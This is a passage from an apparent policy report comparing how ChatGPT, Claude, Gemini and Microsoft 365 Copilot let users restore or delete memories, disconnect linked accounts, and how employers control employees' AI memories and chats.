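OpenAI lists version history among the controls for saved memories on some plans, but does not explain whether users can restore an old version. Claude's users can export their memory as a backup and import it again, a feature that Anthropic calls experimental. Without a backup, they cannot undo a memory reset. Before importing a backup, they would have to check the file for facts they had deleted since the export, to avoid restoring them.

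Being able to restore an earlier version would be especially useful in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which automatically merges related memories and updates old ones. If it merged the Northside entry with two true preferences, the user might have to delete all three and enter the true ones again. Microsoft (2026) announced on 21 August that it was developing a way to keep past versions of memory items. The feature is meant for administrators investigating security or compliance problems, not for users who want to repair a mistake. It would also preserve some of what a user had tried to remove.

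Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let users correct or delete a false preference, but they describe no setting that finds the appointments made because of it. The settings in all four products therefore fall well short on recoverability, one of the six axes that Ding and colleagues propose.

### Disconnecting an account

When a user disconnects their mailbox from ChatGPT, ChatGPT can't read new messages, but past conversations that used the mailbox stay in the history. According to Google, Gemini users who want to remove an app's information must disconnect the app and delete every chat that contains the information, because either could supply it again. If a user deletes an email in Gmail itself, Gemini's behaviour may not change for days. Deleting Gemini's records also doesn't take back anything Gemini has already sent to another company.

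Anthropic avoids much of this problem in Claude's Personal Finance feature. Once Claude uses a linked account in a chat, it is designed not to save anything from that chat to memory or find the chat in later searches, so the user has little to delete after unlinking a bank account. The same rule would suit a mailbox or a medical record, though an assistant that remembered nothing from email would be less convenient.

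An assistant can also regain access to a user's apps without the user approving it again. Turning off Gemini's "Keep activity" setting makes some connected apps unavailable, including Google Workspace, which contains Gmail. Turning it back on restores access to the apps the user had previously connected. Someone who turned it off for privacy and turned it on months later to use another feature may have forgotten that Gemini could read their mail. It would be safer for Gemini to ask the user again before restoring access.

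Gemini uses a remote browser for tasks on websites, and the browser stores the cookies that keep it signed in. Deleting the browser's data signs it out of every site at once. This is a quick way to cut off access if something has gone wrong, but it is inconvenient for a user who wants to sign out of only one site, such as a clinic's.

### When an employer controls the settings

At work, someone other than the user may control the user's chats and memories. In March, people with a work or school account couldn't delete their Gemini chats themselves, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. Microsoft 365 Copilot stores memories in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox. Administrators can search this folder and read temporary chats, so an employer could learn about an employee's migraines from a request for help with a sick note.

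Administrators' powers over what Copilot stores are weaker. In May they couldn't forbid particular kinds of information or set a retention period for memories. A hospital could switch memory off, but it couldn't leave memory on and exclude health details. Copilot's memory actions also didn't appear in the audit log of Purview, Microsoft's compliance tool. Claude's logs record when an owner switches memory on or off for an organisation, but not when a member edits an entry. This protects employees from some surveillance, but an investigator may be unable to find out when an employee changed or removed a false preference.

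In August, an owner who switched off Claude's memory for an organisation immediately and permanently deleted every member's entries. By 23 November, switching it off left the entries in place, and Claude could use them again if the owner turned memory back on. The newer version protects members from losing useful memories through someone else's decision. But members can't see or delete their own entries while memory is off, so an employee who wants to erase "has migraines" has to wait until the owner turns it back on. An owner who remembers the August rule might also switch memory off to erase everyone's data, without realising that the entries remain.
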